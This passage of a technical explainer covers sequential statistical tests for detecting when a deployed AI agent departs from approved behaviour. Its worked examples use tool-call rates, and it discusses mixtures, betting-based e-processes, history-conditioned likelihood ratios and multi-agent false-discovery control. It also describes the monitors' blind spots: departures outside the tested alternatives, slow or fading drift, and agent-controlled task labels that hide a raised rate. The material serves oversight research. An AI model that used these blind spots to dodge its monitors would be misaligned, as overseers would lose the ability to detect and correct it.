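Robbins and David Siegmund developed another method, in which the operator estimates the departed rate from the calls already seen and uses it to score the next one. Write r_(i−1) for the estimate after i − 1 calls. The running product is

W_n = product over i of P(x_i; r_(i−1))/P0(x_i),

where P(x; r) is the probability of call x when the network-call rate is r. When the agent is normal, the next multiplier averages 1 whatever r is, as it does for any fixed P1. The product is therefore a test martingale, and the 1/alpha threshold still works. The operator only has to fix the estimate before the next call arrives.

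The raw share of network calls would be a poor estimate because it is zero until the first network call, which would then multiply the product by zero and end the test. A simple remedy is to start with 50 imaginary calls, three of them network calls, so that after k network calls in n real ones the estimate is (3 + k)/(50 + n). The estimate starts at 6%. In the first invented stream it reaches 7.5% just before call 71, which raises the product from 36 to 136 and triggers the alarm.

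The loss comes from scoring early calls with estimates that later prove wrong. With a sensible estimate of one unknown rate, the total loss grows roughly as ½ ln n, much as it does for a continuous mixture. The two methods often coincide. The imaginary-call rule gives the same product as a suitably weighted mixture over all rates, and the four-rate mixture scores each new call with a weighted average of its four rates. That average starts at 5.75% and rises to 8.4% after call 71.

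### Maximising over alternatives

At call 71 the observed share of network calls is 9.9%. Rescoring all 71 calls with that rate gives a likelihood ratio of 336, well above the 136 from estimates made in advance. This is the *generalised likelihood ratio*:

G_n = largest value, over all r, of the product of P(x_i; r)/P0(x_i).

Gary Lorden analysed sequential tests of this kind in 1973. G_n is always at least as large as the likelihood ratio for the true rate, but only because the bet is chosen after the result is known. After one call, the best-fitting rate is 100% if it was a network call and 0% if it was not. The average of G_1 under the reference is therefore 0.02 × (1/0.02) + 0.98 × (1/0.98) = 2, whereas a fair bet would average 1. After 100 calls the average is about 13. Ville's inequality therefore does not apply, so a threshold of 100 does not guarantee a false-alarm probability of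 at most 1%. G_n exceeds 100 if two of the first four calls are network calls.

The operator can calculate a higher threshold, as in the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues introduced for monitoring drug and vaccine safety. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes the test statistic as the log of the generalised likelihood ratio, set to zero when the estimated rate is no higher than the reference. Investigators compute the threshold before they start, from alpha, the number of looks and the expected amount of data at each look. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used MaxSPRT to compare the rates of medical events after vaccination with their background rates each month.

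Vaccine safety researchers can plan the number of looks because a campaign has a foreseeable size. An operator whose monitoring has no planned endpoint could instead let the threshold rise. For yes/no records, a threshold of 2√n/alpha keeps the false-alarm probability at or below alpha however long the test runs. At call 71 this threshold is about 1,700, five times the observed value of 336, so the test would continue. For an agent that runs indefinitely, a mixture or an advance estimate is usually simpler. Maximising is more attractive when the number of looks is fixed and the operator can simulate the threshold.

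### Evidence as winnings

The mixture and the advance estimate are both special cases of *testing by betting*, in which a bettor plays the same fair game as the gambler in the one-sided SPRT but may change the stake before each observation. For the tool-call log, let x be 1 for a network call and 0 for any other call. The wealth evolves as

W_n = W_(n−1) × (1 + λ_n(x_n − 0.02)),

where the bettor chooses the bet λ_n before seeing x_n. Any bet between −1.02 and 50 keeps the wealth from going negative. Under the reference, x averages 0.02, so every such bet is fair. A bet of 2.04 multiplies the wealth by 3 at a network call and by 0.959 at any other call, exactly as in the SPRT built for 6%.

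*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) shows that every fair bet on an outcome is a likelihood ratio for some alternative, even if the bettor had none in mind. Here the bet λ implies an alternative network-call rate of 0.02 × (1 + 0.98λ).

By the drift identity, when the true behaviour is Q and the bet's implied alternative is P1, the log of the wealth grows by D(Q||P0) − D(Q||P1) per call on average. D(Q||P1) is never negative and is zero only when P1 equals Q, so the wealth grows fastest when the bet uses Q as the alternative. This log-optimal bet multiplies the wealth by the likelihood ratio of Q to P0 at each call, and its growth rate is the KL divergence D(Q||P0). *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) derives the same result from Gibbs' inequality and extends it to wealth at any stopping time. Betting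 too much slows the growth or reverses it. If the true rate is 4%, betting as if it were 6% halves the growth rate, and betting as if it were 10% makes the log of the wealth fall on average.

Betting also works when nobody can write down a likelihood. Suppose a reviewer gives each action a badness score between 0 and 1, and the approved agent's expected score is at most 0.02 whatever it has done before. Any bet λ between 0 and 50 then gives an average multiplier of at most 1 for the approved agent, even if the operator knows nothing else about how the scores are distributed.

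The bettor must still learn a good bet from past scores. Researchers measure the loss from learning by *regret*, the gap between the log-wealth of the best fixed bet, chosen with hindsight, and the bettor's own log-wealth. Durand and Wintenberger (2025), in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*, derive upper limits on the expected detection time from upper limits on regret. They allow for departures that fade as the data accumulate, and show that the test may never detect a departure that fades fast enough.

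The range of permitted bets also affects how fast the bettor's wealth can grow. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, consider tests that compare two streams of scores between 0 and 1. Many such tests restrict the bet to half its safe maximum so that one bad outcome cannot wipe out the bettor. If the two scores differ by only 0.1, the largest permitted bet then adds at most 5% to the bettor's wealth, while a full bet would add 10%. Chen and Wang replace this restriction with a penalty that rises steeply near the limits, which lets the bet grow when the differences are small.

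Log-optimal betting is also the wrong aim when there is a deadline. Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, find that a bettor who is far behind schedule can do better with larger bets, and one who is ahead with smaller ones. Suppose the bettor has 20 dollars, one call left, and needs 100 dollars to raise an alarm. The bet that triples the wealth at a network call can reach only 60. A bet that multiplies it by five does worse on average in log terms, but it could reach 100.

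### Tolerating small differences

Suppose an operator accepts any rate up to 3%. The null hypothesis is then a set of distributions 𝒫, which statisticians call a *composite null*, and the false-alarm probability must be at most alpha under every distribution in 𝒫.

The lower bound on detection time applies to each member separately. If a test is certain to detect Q, its expected wait is at least ln(1/alpha)/D(Q||P) for every tolerated P. The strictest of these limits comes from the tolerated distribution that is hardest to tell from Q. The quantity that replaces D(Q||P0) is therefore

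KL_inf(Q, 𝒫) = the smallest D(Q||P) over all P in 𝒫.

Strictly, KL_inf is an infimum, because a smallest value may not exist. When the agent departs to 6%, the nearest tolerated rate is 3% and KL_inf is 0.0121 nats. The minimum expected wait at an alpha of 1% rises from 172 calls to about 382. The wait increases much more for departures just outside the tolerance. A rate of 3.5% takes about 980 calls to distinguish from 2%, but about 11,300 to distinguish from 3%.

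In this example, the operator can run the SPRT with 3% as the reference, because a lower rate doesn't make false alarms more likely. More complicated sets need an e-process. This can be pictured as a separate bettor playing against each tolerated distribution, with the evidence equal to the wealth of the poorest bettor. Whichever tolerated distribution is true, the evidence never exceeds the wealth of the bettor playing against it, so the evidence has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. Agrawal and colleagues explain that this generality is necessary because, for some sets, a running product whose expected change is zero or negative at each step under every member can never increase. They prove that an e-process whose evidence grows at the rate KL_inf attains the lower bound as alpha shrinks, almost surely and, under a further condition, on average. Such e-processes exist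 for many kinds of tolerance, including all distributions within a given KL divergence of P0.

*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) defines tolerance differently, by allowing a small fraction of the data to come from any distribution. With a fraction of 1%, the tolerated network-call rate could be as high as 0.99 × 2% + 1% = 2.98%. The method estimates the alternative from past observations and keeps its false-alarm guarantee without further assumptions, but any claim about its speed requires additional assumptions.

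Tolerance also helps when the operator has only estimated the reference. If 20 of 1,000 approved calls were network calls, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.2% and 3.1%. Estimating the alternative from data is safe, but treating an estimated reference as exact can push the error rate above its intended level. Zhou and colleagues give an example with a test meant to have a 5% chance of wrongly trusting a stored answer. The chance was 34% when they estimated the reference from 20 runs, 25% with 100 runs and 8% with 1,000.

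Drug-safety researchers face the same problem. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* warns that a baseline rate from historical records has its own variability. The conditional MaxSPRT, described in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, compares the historical and new data directly and accounts for the uncertainty in both. An operator with many approved records could instead treat every rate that is plausible given those records as acceptable, but detecting a departure would then take longer.

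### Departures outside the mixture

An operator who uses a mixture must still choose which departures it covers. For a single yes/no record, this choice is nearly unnecessary, because a mixture over every rate from 0 to 100% will eventually detect any rate other than 2%. But the four-rate mixture will probably never raise an alarm if a departed agent makes network calls only 1% of the time, because all four likelihood ratios then fall on average. Adding 1% as a fifth alternative with equal weight raises the evidence needed for an alarm by at most another 0.22 nats, or about eight calls at a rate of 6%.

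A test can cover many possible departures with little extra delay as long as the list of alternatives grows slowly. Suppose the log records 20 yes/no features of each call, such as whether it used the network or opened a customer's file. A mixture in which any one feature may become more or less common has 40 alternatives, and it lowers the log-likelihood ratio by at most ln 40 = 3.7 nats compared with testing the correct alternative alone. If every feature may independently rise, fall or stay the same, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and the reduction can be as large as 22 nats. For a departure that adds an average of 0.0267 nats of evidence per call, a 22-nat reduction delays detection by about 820 calls.

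Even this mixture covers only changes in how often each feature occurs. Suppose the departed agent still makes 2% of its calls over the network, but now makes them straight after opening a customer's file. Each feature is as common as before, so a mixture over their separate rates provides no evidence of a departure, however finely the operator divides those rates. Automatic betting has the same limitation when it considers only rates, because its bets also imply alternatives. To detect the new pattern, the test needs an alternative in which the probability of a network call depends on the call before it.

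## Agents whose actions depend on state and history

An agent's next action usually depends on what it has just done and read, so both distributions in the likelihood ratio should depend on that history too. For example, an agent may still make 2% of its calls over the network but become more likely to make them just after opening a customer's file. Suppose one call in ten opens such a file. The approved agent makes a network call 2% of the time, whatever came before. The changed agent makes one 11% of the time straight after opening a file and 1% of the time otherwise, which averages 2%.

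The operator can detect this departure by scoring each call by the log of its *conditional likelihood ratio*, P1(x | history)/P0(x | history), where the history is everything in the record before the call. A network call scores ln(0.11/0.02) = +1.70 immediately after a file call and ln(0.01/0.02) = −0.69 anywhere else, so whether it is evidence for or against a departure depends on the call before it.

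The history can include much more than the previous call. Xie treats a language model's response as a draw from a distribution that depends on the current prompt and the whole interaction so far. In this model, the prompt may also depend on earlier responses.

### The false-alarm guarantee survives

For any history h, the average multiplier under the reference is

Σ P0(x | h) × P1(x | h)/P0(x | h) = Σ P1(x | h) = 1.

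The running product M_n is therefore still a test martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/alpha on a normal agent is at most alpha. The calls don't need to be independent. The bound holds even if a user, a website or an attacker chooses the next input after seeing what the agent did, because the history is already fixed when the agent acts.

The operator also doesn't need a model of the users or the websites. The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the probabilities of the responses to them. If users and websites respond to an action in the same way under both hypotheses, the response probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio.

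P0 has to give the right probabilities after every history, not just the right long-run average. Suppose an approved agent fetches web pages in bursts. Its next call is a network call 50% of the time after a network call and 1.02% of the time after any other call, which gives a long-run rate of 2%. Consider a test that treats the calls as independent, with a reference rate of 2%, an alternative of 6% and an alpha of 1%. A burst of four network calls adds 4.4 nats to its log-likelihood ratio, and one burst in eight is at least that long. This test has between a 12% and a 17% chance of eventually raising a false alarm. A test that uses the two conditional rates as its reference keeps that chance at or below 1%.

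### How fast the evidence arrives

In the customer-file example, the departed agent produces 0.102 nats per call straight after opening a file and 0.0031 nats per call elsewhere. The long-run rate is the *state-averaged KL divergence*:

D̄ = Σ μ(s) D(s),

where D(s) is the divergence between the departed and approved behaviour in state s, and μ(s) is the share of time that the departed agent spends in that state. Here D̄ is 0.1 × 0.102 + 0.9 × 0.0031 = 0.0130 nats per call. At an alpha of 1%, the expected wait before overshoot is about 355 calls, and nearly four-fifths of the evidence comes from the tenth of calls that follow a file.

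The weights μ(s) describe how often the departed agent visits each state, and the approved agent may visit them at different rates. If the departed agent opened files on only 2% of its calls, D̄ would fall to 0.0051 and the wait would rise to about 900 calls.

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Etienne Gauthier, Francis Bach and Michael Jordan, uses D̄ to bound the detection time in *stochastic games*. In these games, the players' actions determine both their rewards and the chances of each possible next state. If the test raises an alarm when M_n reaches b, the stated bound is

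E(T) ≤ (ln b + C)/D̄,

where C is the largest size, positive or negative, that one action's log-likelihood ratio can have. The customer-file example has a C of 1.70, so the bound at b = 100 is 486 calls.

The bound requires the states to form a Markov chain under the departed policy, so that the next state depends on the past only through the current one. The chain must settle into fixed long-run shares μ(s), and its first state must be drawn according to those shares. The approved policy must also give a positive probability to every action that the departed policy can take.

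These conditions are not quite enough. The proof assumes that the next state has the distribution μ whatever came before it, which holds for independent states but not for Markov chains in general. Suppose an agent spends half its calls on tasks where a departure raises the network rate from 2% to 6%, and half on tasks where it acts exactly as before. The average divergence is 0.0134 nats, and the bound is 427 calls. But if each kind of task lasts 2,000 calls on average, half of the runs start in an uninformative task and provide no evidence for about 2,000 calls, so the expected wait is at least 1,000 calls.

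*Multi-armed bandit problem with precedence relations* gives the form of Wald's identity that Markov chains need:

E(S_T) = D̄ × E(T) + E[γ(X_0)] − E[γ(X_T)],

where X_0 and X_T are the first and last states. The function γ(s) measures how much more evidence than average a run collects if it starts in state s. In the example with long tasks, γ differs by about 27 nats between the two kinds of task, nearly six times the alarm threshold of 4.61. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) bounds such terms using spectral properties of the chain, which describe how quickly it forgets where it started.

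The extra terms do not grow with the threshold, so ln(1/alpha)/D̄ is still the right approximation when alpha is small enough. But for an agent that works on long tasks, the wait at an ordinary alpha may depend mainly on when the agent next starts a task that reveals the departure.

### Checking play against an approved policy

Game theory offers a natural standard of normal behaviour for interacting agents. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. Checking this directly in a stochastic game would require knowing how whole games would have gone under other strategies, which Gauthier and colleagues call computationally intractable. They instead test *compliance*: whether a player follows a specified policy, which may be a computed equilibrium, or has moved towards a chosen alternative.

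Their first experiment uses a soccer game on a 5-by-4 grid, in which an attacker tries to carry a ball past a defender whose moves fail a quarter of the time. For the attacker's approved policy, the researchers computed an equilibrium policy and mixed in 5% random play, so that every action had a probability of at least 1%. They then made a timid policy by taking 90% of the probability of advancing and reassigning it to retreating or waiting. The suspect attacker played the timid policy with weight ε and the approved policy otherwise, for five values of ε from 5% to 50%.

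With a false-alarm limit of 5% and 150 runs at each value of ε, the average detection time followed 1/ε². This is the same inverse-square law seen for small departures, but with a reference that depends on the state of play. The law is only an approximation at larger values of ε. In an open position, where the approved attacker advances 96% of the time, the divergence is 0.030 nats per move when ε is 5% and 1.09 when it is 50%. This is a 36-fold increase, whereas a strict square law would give a 100-fold increase. The researchers fitted the theoretical curve to the result at 50%, so the comparison tests the curve's shape but not the predicted number of moves.

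In the soccer game, the monitor was given ε, the size of the departure. In a second game, three predators chase one prey on a 10 by 10 grid, and the monitor is not given ε. The reference is a random walk, and the suspect predator mixes in a chasing strategy with a weight between 5% and 80%. The monitor averages the likelihood ratios for weights of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, similar to the earlier mixture over four network-call rates. Detection time again scaled as 1/ε².

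This scaling cannot continue for much smaller departures without a finer grid. A suspect with a weight of 5% is about halfway between the random walk and the nearest alternative on the grid, so the evidence barely grows on average. Below 5%, the evidence would tend to fall.

One sample run of this game shows why the alarm must sound the first time the evidence crosses the threshold. The suspect's weight was 60%, and the evidence rose to 30.2 after eight moves, passing the threshold of 20. Two moves later it had fallen to 4.5, so a monitor that checked only every ten moves would have missed the crossing.

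Both games have a small set of states and policies with known probabilities, and neither uses a language model. The results support the predicted scaling with ε, but they don't show that a monitor could obtain P0(action | history) for an agent whose history is thousands of words long. Like an SPRT, the method also assumes that any deviation has been present since monitoring began. The CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts rules, which allow a deviation to begin later, can use the same conditional ratios.

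### When the monitor knows only the payoffs

Sometimes the monitor can compute what each action would have earned but has no access to the approved policy. Gauthier and colleagues test for equilibrium from the payoffs alone, in games where the same players face the same choices every round. They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. For each player and each alternative action, let X be the payoff of the player's actual action minus the payoff the alternative would have earned. In equilibrium, X cannot average less than zero, so the multiplier 1 − λX, for a bet λ between 0 and 1, averages at most 1. The running product of these multipliers therefore has the same false-alarm guarantee as a test martingale.

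If the smallest average gain worth detecting is η, the best bet against the least favourable payoffs is λ = η. An operator who cannot choose η may average over all bets from 0 to 1, which gives a guaranteed expected detection time of at most

12 × (ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2))/η².

With b = 100 and η = 0.1, that is about 10,400 rounds. Detection can take far fewer rounds in actual games. In one of their examples with η = 0.1, the player lost 0.6 relative to the alternative in 18% of rounds, gained 0.5 in 2% and broke even in the rest. The best bet for those payoffs would be 1.67, which is above the permitted maximum, so raising the bet from 0.05 to 0.4 made detection steadily faster.

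Larger bets also brought the false-alarm rate closer to the permitted limit. With a limit of 20% and no deviation, the test raised false alarms in 1% of 300 runs at a bet of 0.05 and in 15% at a bet of 0.4.

The payoff test assumes that the players draw their joint actions independently from one fixed strategy in every round, so unlike the compliance test, it doesn't allow actions to depend on history. It also needs the payoffs of actions nobody took, which may require a model of the environment. The compliance test needs the target policy instead of those payoffs. Gauthier and colleagues name these as the main limitations and leave open how agents that learn would respond to being detected.

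### A change in the tasks

An agent can behave as approved and still produce a different log because its users ask for different things. Suppose network calls make up 11% of the approved agent's calls during web research and 1% during other tasks. If research accounts for 10% of all its calls, the overall rate of network calls is 2%. If users then ask for more research and its share rises to 50%, the overall rate becomes 0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 1% = 6%, although the agent treats each task as before.

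A test of 6% against 2% that ignores the task raises an alarm after about 187 calls on average, as it would for a real departure. A test conditioned on the task uses 11% and 1% as its reference rates. The operator might triple both for the alternative, to 33% and 3%, which also gives 6% overall under the normal mix of tasks. The table shows the average change in each log-likelihood sum, in nats per call.

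| Situation | Research share of calls | Overall network rate | Test that ignores the task | Test conditioned on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 2% | −0.019 | −0.021 |
| Users ask for more research | 50% | 6% | +0.027 | −0.070 |
| Agent triples its network use on every task | 10% | 6% | +0.027 | +0.029 |
| Research stops and agent doubles its network use on other tasks | 0% | 2% | −0.019 | +0.002 |

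When only the tasks change, the conditional sum falls, and the false-alarm probability stays at or below alpha however the mix varies. When the agent changes, the conditional test is slightly faster, taking about 158 calls compared with 172, ignoring overshoot in both cases. In the last row, the two changes cancel out in the overall rate. The conditional test still accumulates evidence, but slowly, because the operator designed it to detect a tripling.

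Hospitals have the same problem, since a surgeon who takes harder cases will lose more patients. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system using risk adjusted sequential probability ratio testing* applied a risk-adjusted SPRT to 23,020 heart-bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007, to detect hospitals where the odds of death within 30 days were at least twice the expected odds. Over 83 hospital-years, the test flagged six cases at three hospitals, compared with five cases at two hospitals in the state's reports.

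Some properties of a risk-adjusted monitor still depend on the case mix. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* studies how changes in the mix of patients affect the number of false alarms from a CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's risk. For agents, Ville's inequality holds for any mix of tasks, but if an operator calculates a CUSUM threshold to give an average run length of exactly 10,000 calls with 10% research, the average run length will change when the share of research changes.

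The task label also has to come from a source the agent does not control. If a malicious document causes the agent to label its work as web research, a test conditioned on that label will treat an 11% rate as normal. A label taken from the user's request before the agent starts work is safer. An operator who also wants to detect changes in the requests can run a separate test on them.

### Adapting to new inputs

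*WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) combines a test on the inputs with a test on how outcomes relate to inputs. It monitors predictive models, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from medical records. A *covariate shift* changes the inputs, for example when the hospital starts to admit younger patients. A *concept shift* changes the outcomes to expect from the same inputs, for example when a new microbial strain is especially severe in children.

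The method needs no formula for P0. It scores how strange each new case is, for example by the gap between the predicted and true outcomes, and ranks that score among those of earlier cases. If the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, then every rank is also equally likely, so the wealth of someone betting on the next rank is a test martingale.

A standard test of this kind raises an alarm when the inputs change, even if the predictions remain good. *WATCH* instead gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new inputs. In the research example, where research rises from 10% of calls to 50%, each earlier research call would get a weight of 5 and every other earlier call a weight of 0.56. *WATCH* estimates these weights as the data arrive, starting when the test on the inputs detects a shift. If the main test later raises an alarm too, the inputs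 have changed too much for reweighting to correct. An alarm from the main test alone points to a concept shift.

Prinster and colleagues used survey data about medical spending and changed the mix of inputs after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The prediction intervals still met their 90% reliability target, so alarms were unnecessary. The standard test raised alarms, while *WATCH* adapted and, on average over 200 runs, raised none. On images with increasing brightness distortion, the standard test reacted to a very mild shift. *WATCH* raised no alarm for mild or medium distortion, but did for the most severe, when only 30% of the images were clean.

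They also compared the average delay in detecting harmful concept shifts with that of the risk-tracking method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The first pair of columns shows results with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, and the second pair shows results with the average run length set to 20,000 cases.

| Data | *WATCH*, 1% limit | Risk tracking, 1% limit | *WATCH*, run length 20,000 | Risk tracking, run length 20,000 |
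|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

*WATCH* is more than three times as fast under the 1% limit. With a fixed run length, its advantage is much smaller, and it has none on the bike-sharing data. The standard rank test is about as fast as *WATCH* throughout, so reweighting mainly prevents unnecessary alarms.

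The researchers monitored small neural networks and left AI agents to future work. One difficulty with agents may be that the paper's theorem requires each observation to be independent of the *order* of the earlier ones, given the unordered collection of their values. The researchers say their experiments satisfy this condition, but an agent violates it if its next call depends on the previous one. The condition comes from a correction in the paper's fifth version. Earlier versions claimed that the weighted ranks were independent under almost any null hypothesis, but a counterexample with three observations shows that they need not be.

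When agents interact, each agent's messages become part of another's prompt, so their inputs can drift without any outside cause. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that this drift makes fixed baselines useless and develops charts that adapt to it. The objection is fair for a fixed overall rate, but too strong for a reference conditioned on the messages an agent has received, which need not change when the messages do. A baseline that adapts to drift can also adapt to a slow departure and so miss it.

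### Many agents at once

An operator who tests each of 1,000 normal agents at an alpha of 1% can expect up to ten false alarms. The simplest remedy is a *union bound*. The chance of at least one false alarm, called the *family-wise error rate*, is at most the sum of the individual tests' chances, so giving each test an alpha of 0.001% keeps it at or below 1%. This holds however the agents depend on one another, and it also applies to 100 agents with ten monitors each.

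The stricter alpha raises each threshold by ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats. At 0.0267 nats per call, this adds about 258 calls to the running example, so the expected wait rises from 172 calls to about 430. Detection therefore takes 2.5 times as long when the number of tests increases a thousandfold. A CUSUM needs about the same threshold increase. If each agent has an average run length of 10,000 calls, the 1,000 agents together raise about one false alarm for every ten calls each agent makes. Raising the threshold by about 6.9 nats reduces this to one false alarm across the fleet in the time each agent makes 10,000 calls.

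A reviewer who checks every alarm may accept a few false ones if most are real. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of alarms that are false, where the share counts as zero if there are no alarms. The *e-BH* procedure uses the wealth from each agent's test to keep this rate at or below a target, alpha. With K agents, the operator finds the largest number k for which at least k agents have a wealth of K/(k × alpha) or more, and flags those agents. The table shows the wealth each flagged agent needs when K is 1,000 and alpha is 1%.

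| Agents flagged together | Wealth each one needs | Evidence (nats) | Expected wait for one agent (calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 11.5 | 430 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 344 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 258 |

In the proof, k is the number of agents the procedure flags. Each flagged agent's wealth multiplied by k × alpha/K is at least 1, so the number of normal agents flagged is at most k × alpha/K times the total wealth of all normal agents. Dividing by k bounds the false share by alpha/K times that total. Each normal agent's expected wealth is at most 1 and there are at most K normal agents, so the expected false share is at most alpha.

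The procedure saves nothing when a single agent departs, but it helps when many depart for the same reason, such as a faulty model update. A pooled test can then be far quicker, because the operator can multiply the likelihood ratios of all the agents, provided that each ratio is conditioned on the joint history. If every agent moves to the 6% rate, the pooled test needs about 172 calls in total, which 172 agents can supply with one call each. If only one agent departs, the evidence from the 999 normal agents outweighs the evidence from that one.

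Conditioning on a joint history also matters for controlling the false discovery rate. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) shows that the procedure's guarantee can fail when one agent's record reveals another's future. Suppose agent A's log shows what agent B's next call will be, and an operator stops before that call if it is ordinary but waits for it if it is a network call. The average wealth from B's test is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04, although the bet is fair given B's own history. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) proves the guarantee for agents that depend on one another in any way, as long as each process is valid relative to a shared history.

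*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews methods for detecting changes across many streams while controlling the false discovery rate. According to the review, the stopping threshold can rise over time, which makes late changes slow to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues compared e-BH with the union bound using their payoff test. In a game with four hypotheses, e-BH detected deviations 1.15 times as fast on average. In a larger game of rock-paper-scissors, 15 of 20 players chose evenly among the three actions, while the other five chose rock 60% of the time. Testing three alternative actions for each player gave 60 hypotheses. With alpha at 20%, the mean detection time over 200 runs was 2,025 rounds under the union bound and 1,248 under e-BH. When the researchers used the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most suspicious hypotheses and tested only those on later rounds, the mean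 fell to 1,438 rounds under the union bound and 802 under e-BH.

Most alarms in that game flagged the 15 players who had not changed. Paper wins more often against opponents who favour rock, so the unbiased players were the ones who could have scored more by switching. The test correctly detected that the population had left equilibrium, but an operator who suspended the flagged agents would mostly have suspended those whose behaviour had not changed.

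A likelihood-ratio test against the even strategy would flag the five biased players. Each produces 0.148 nats of evidence per round. If the monitor knew the bias in advance, detecting one of them would take about 31 rounds, ignoring overshoot, with the same alpha and a union bound over the 20 players.

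## Computing the evidence when likelihoods are unavailable

Most of the tests so far divide P1(x) by P0(x), which is easy when x is one of two kinds of tool call. The operator can estimate P0 by counting the network calls in the approved agent's log, which make up 2% of the total. Counting fails for most of what an agent produces, because a given plan or paragraph of text may never occur twice. The operator must then record something whose probabilities are available or can be learned, or use a test that doesn't need them.

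### Four kinds of record

| Record | Access needed | What it leaves out | Where P0 comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of each token (the word fragments in which a language model writes) | The approved model, or a supplier that returns its probabilities for a given text | Almost nothing in the agent's text | The approved model computes it |
| Category of each action, such as "network call" | The tool log | Wording and details, such as which file or server | Counts from approved behaviour |
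| Score from a verifier or judge | The agent's output and a second model or a human reviewer | Everything the score does not reflect | A distribution fitted to past scores |
| Embedding (a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text) | The agent's output and an embedding model | Some details, in ways that are hard to predict | Seldom available directly |

Token probabilities come closest to what Wald's test requires, because a language model gives the probability of each next token conditional on everything before it. But the probabilities recorded while an agent works come from whichever model is running, which is Q. To get P0, the operator has to run the agent's text through the approved model with the same sampling settings. The operator also needs a source for P1, such as a second model they suspect has replaced the approved one.

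A judge's scores can focus on the behaviour that matters, but they may shift when the supplier updates the judge, even if the agent has not changed. Embeddings keep more information than a single score, but a few hundred examples are too few to reliably estimate a probability distribution over a thousand related numbers.

### What a summary costs

The data-processing inequality implies that no summary of the agent's behaviour can raise the divergence. Suppose the log doesn't record which calls use the network, so the operator runs a classifier that flags 80% of network calls and 5% of other calls. The approved agent's flag rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%, and the departed agent's is 0.06 × 0.80 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 9.5%. The divergence between these rates is 0.0065 nats, compared with 0.0267 if the log recorded network use. At an alpha of 1%, the expected wait rises from 172 calls to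 about 704.

False positives delay detection more than missed calls do, because they make up three quarters of the approved agent's flags. Without false positives, the test would need about 217 calls, even if the classifier still missed a fifth of network calls. If the classifier caught every network call but kept the 5% false-positive rate, the test would need about 473. The operator must also build the test from the flag rates. A test that compared the flags with the true 2% rate of network calls would raise a false alarm on a normal agent after about 142 calls on average.

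Part of the loss comes from reducing the classifier's output to yes or no. Suppose the classifier instead marks each flag as confident or doubtful, with confident flags on 60% of network calls and 0.5% of others, and doubtful flags on 20% and 4.5%. The overall flag rates are still 80% and 5%, but a test that treats the two kinds separately yields 0.0128 nats per call and needs about 359 calls. Another option is to check fewer calls more carefully. An error-free reviewer who checks a random quarter of the calls provides about as much evidence as the yes/no classifier does from all of them.

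A summary loses no information if the likelihood ratio can still be computed from it. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove a version of the data-processing inequality for change detection, in which only the likelihood ratio keeps all the information in the raw data. So in principle, a single number per observation is enough, however complicated the observation.

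### Learning the ratio from examples

An operator with samples of both approved and departed behaviour can estimate that number by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier gives observation x a probability of having come from the departed sample of

c(x) = P1(x)/(P0(x) + P1(x)).

The classifier's log-odds, ln(c(x)/(1 − c(x))), therefore equal ln(P1(x)/P0(x)). In the running example, a network call is three times as common in the departed sample, so c is 75% and the log-odds are ln 3 = 1.099, the same score as before. If the training data contain nine approved examples for each departed one, the log-odds are too low by ln 9 = 2.197, which the operator has to add back to each score. E-valuator, a monitor for AI agents, also learns its ratio from examples.

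A real classifier only approximates the likelihood ratio, so the average multiplier under P0 may not be 1. If the average is 1.01, the bound on the probability of a false alarm within n calls is alpha × 1.01ⁿ. When alpha is 1%, this bound exceeds 100% before call 500. The operator can check the average on approved records that the classifier has not seen. If it is too high, the operator can raise the threshold or shrink the scores.

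The threshold for an imperfect score Y depends on a correction factor ω, the positive number for which e^(ωY) averages 1 under P0. (One exists if Y averages below zero under P0 but is sometimes positive, and very high scores are rare enough.) Multiplying P0 by e^(ωY) then gives a proper probability distribution, P*, and ωY is the log-likelihood ratio of P* to P0. Adding up Y is therefore the same as running a test built for P*. An alarm threshold of h on the sum of Y keeps the false-alarm probability at or below e^(−ωh), and the evidence per observation is

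ω × (average of Y under Q) = D(Q||P0) − D(Q||P*).

Itkin derives the same limit from a different formula and calls the left-hand side the realised information rate. This rate equals the full divergence only if Y is a multiple of the true log-likelihood ratio. Doubling every score halves ω and leaves the rate unchanged, so making a classifier uniformly more or less confident cannot speed up detection.

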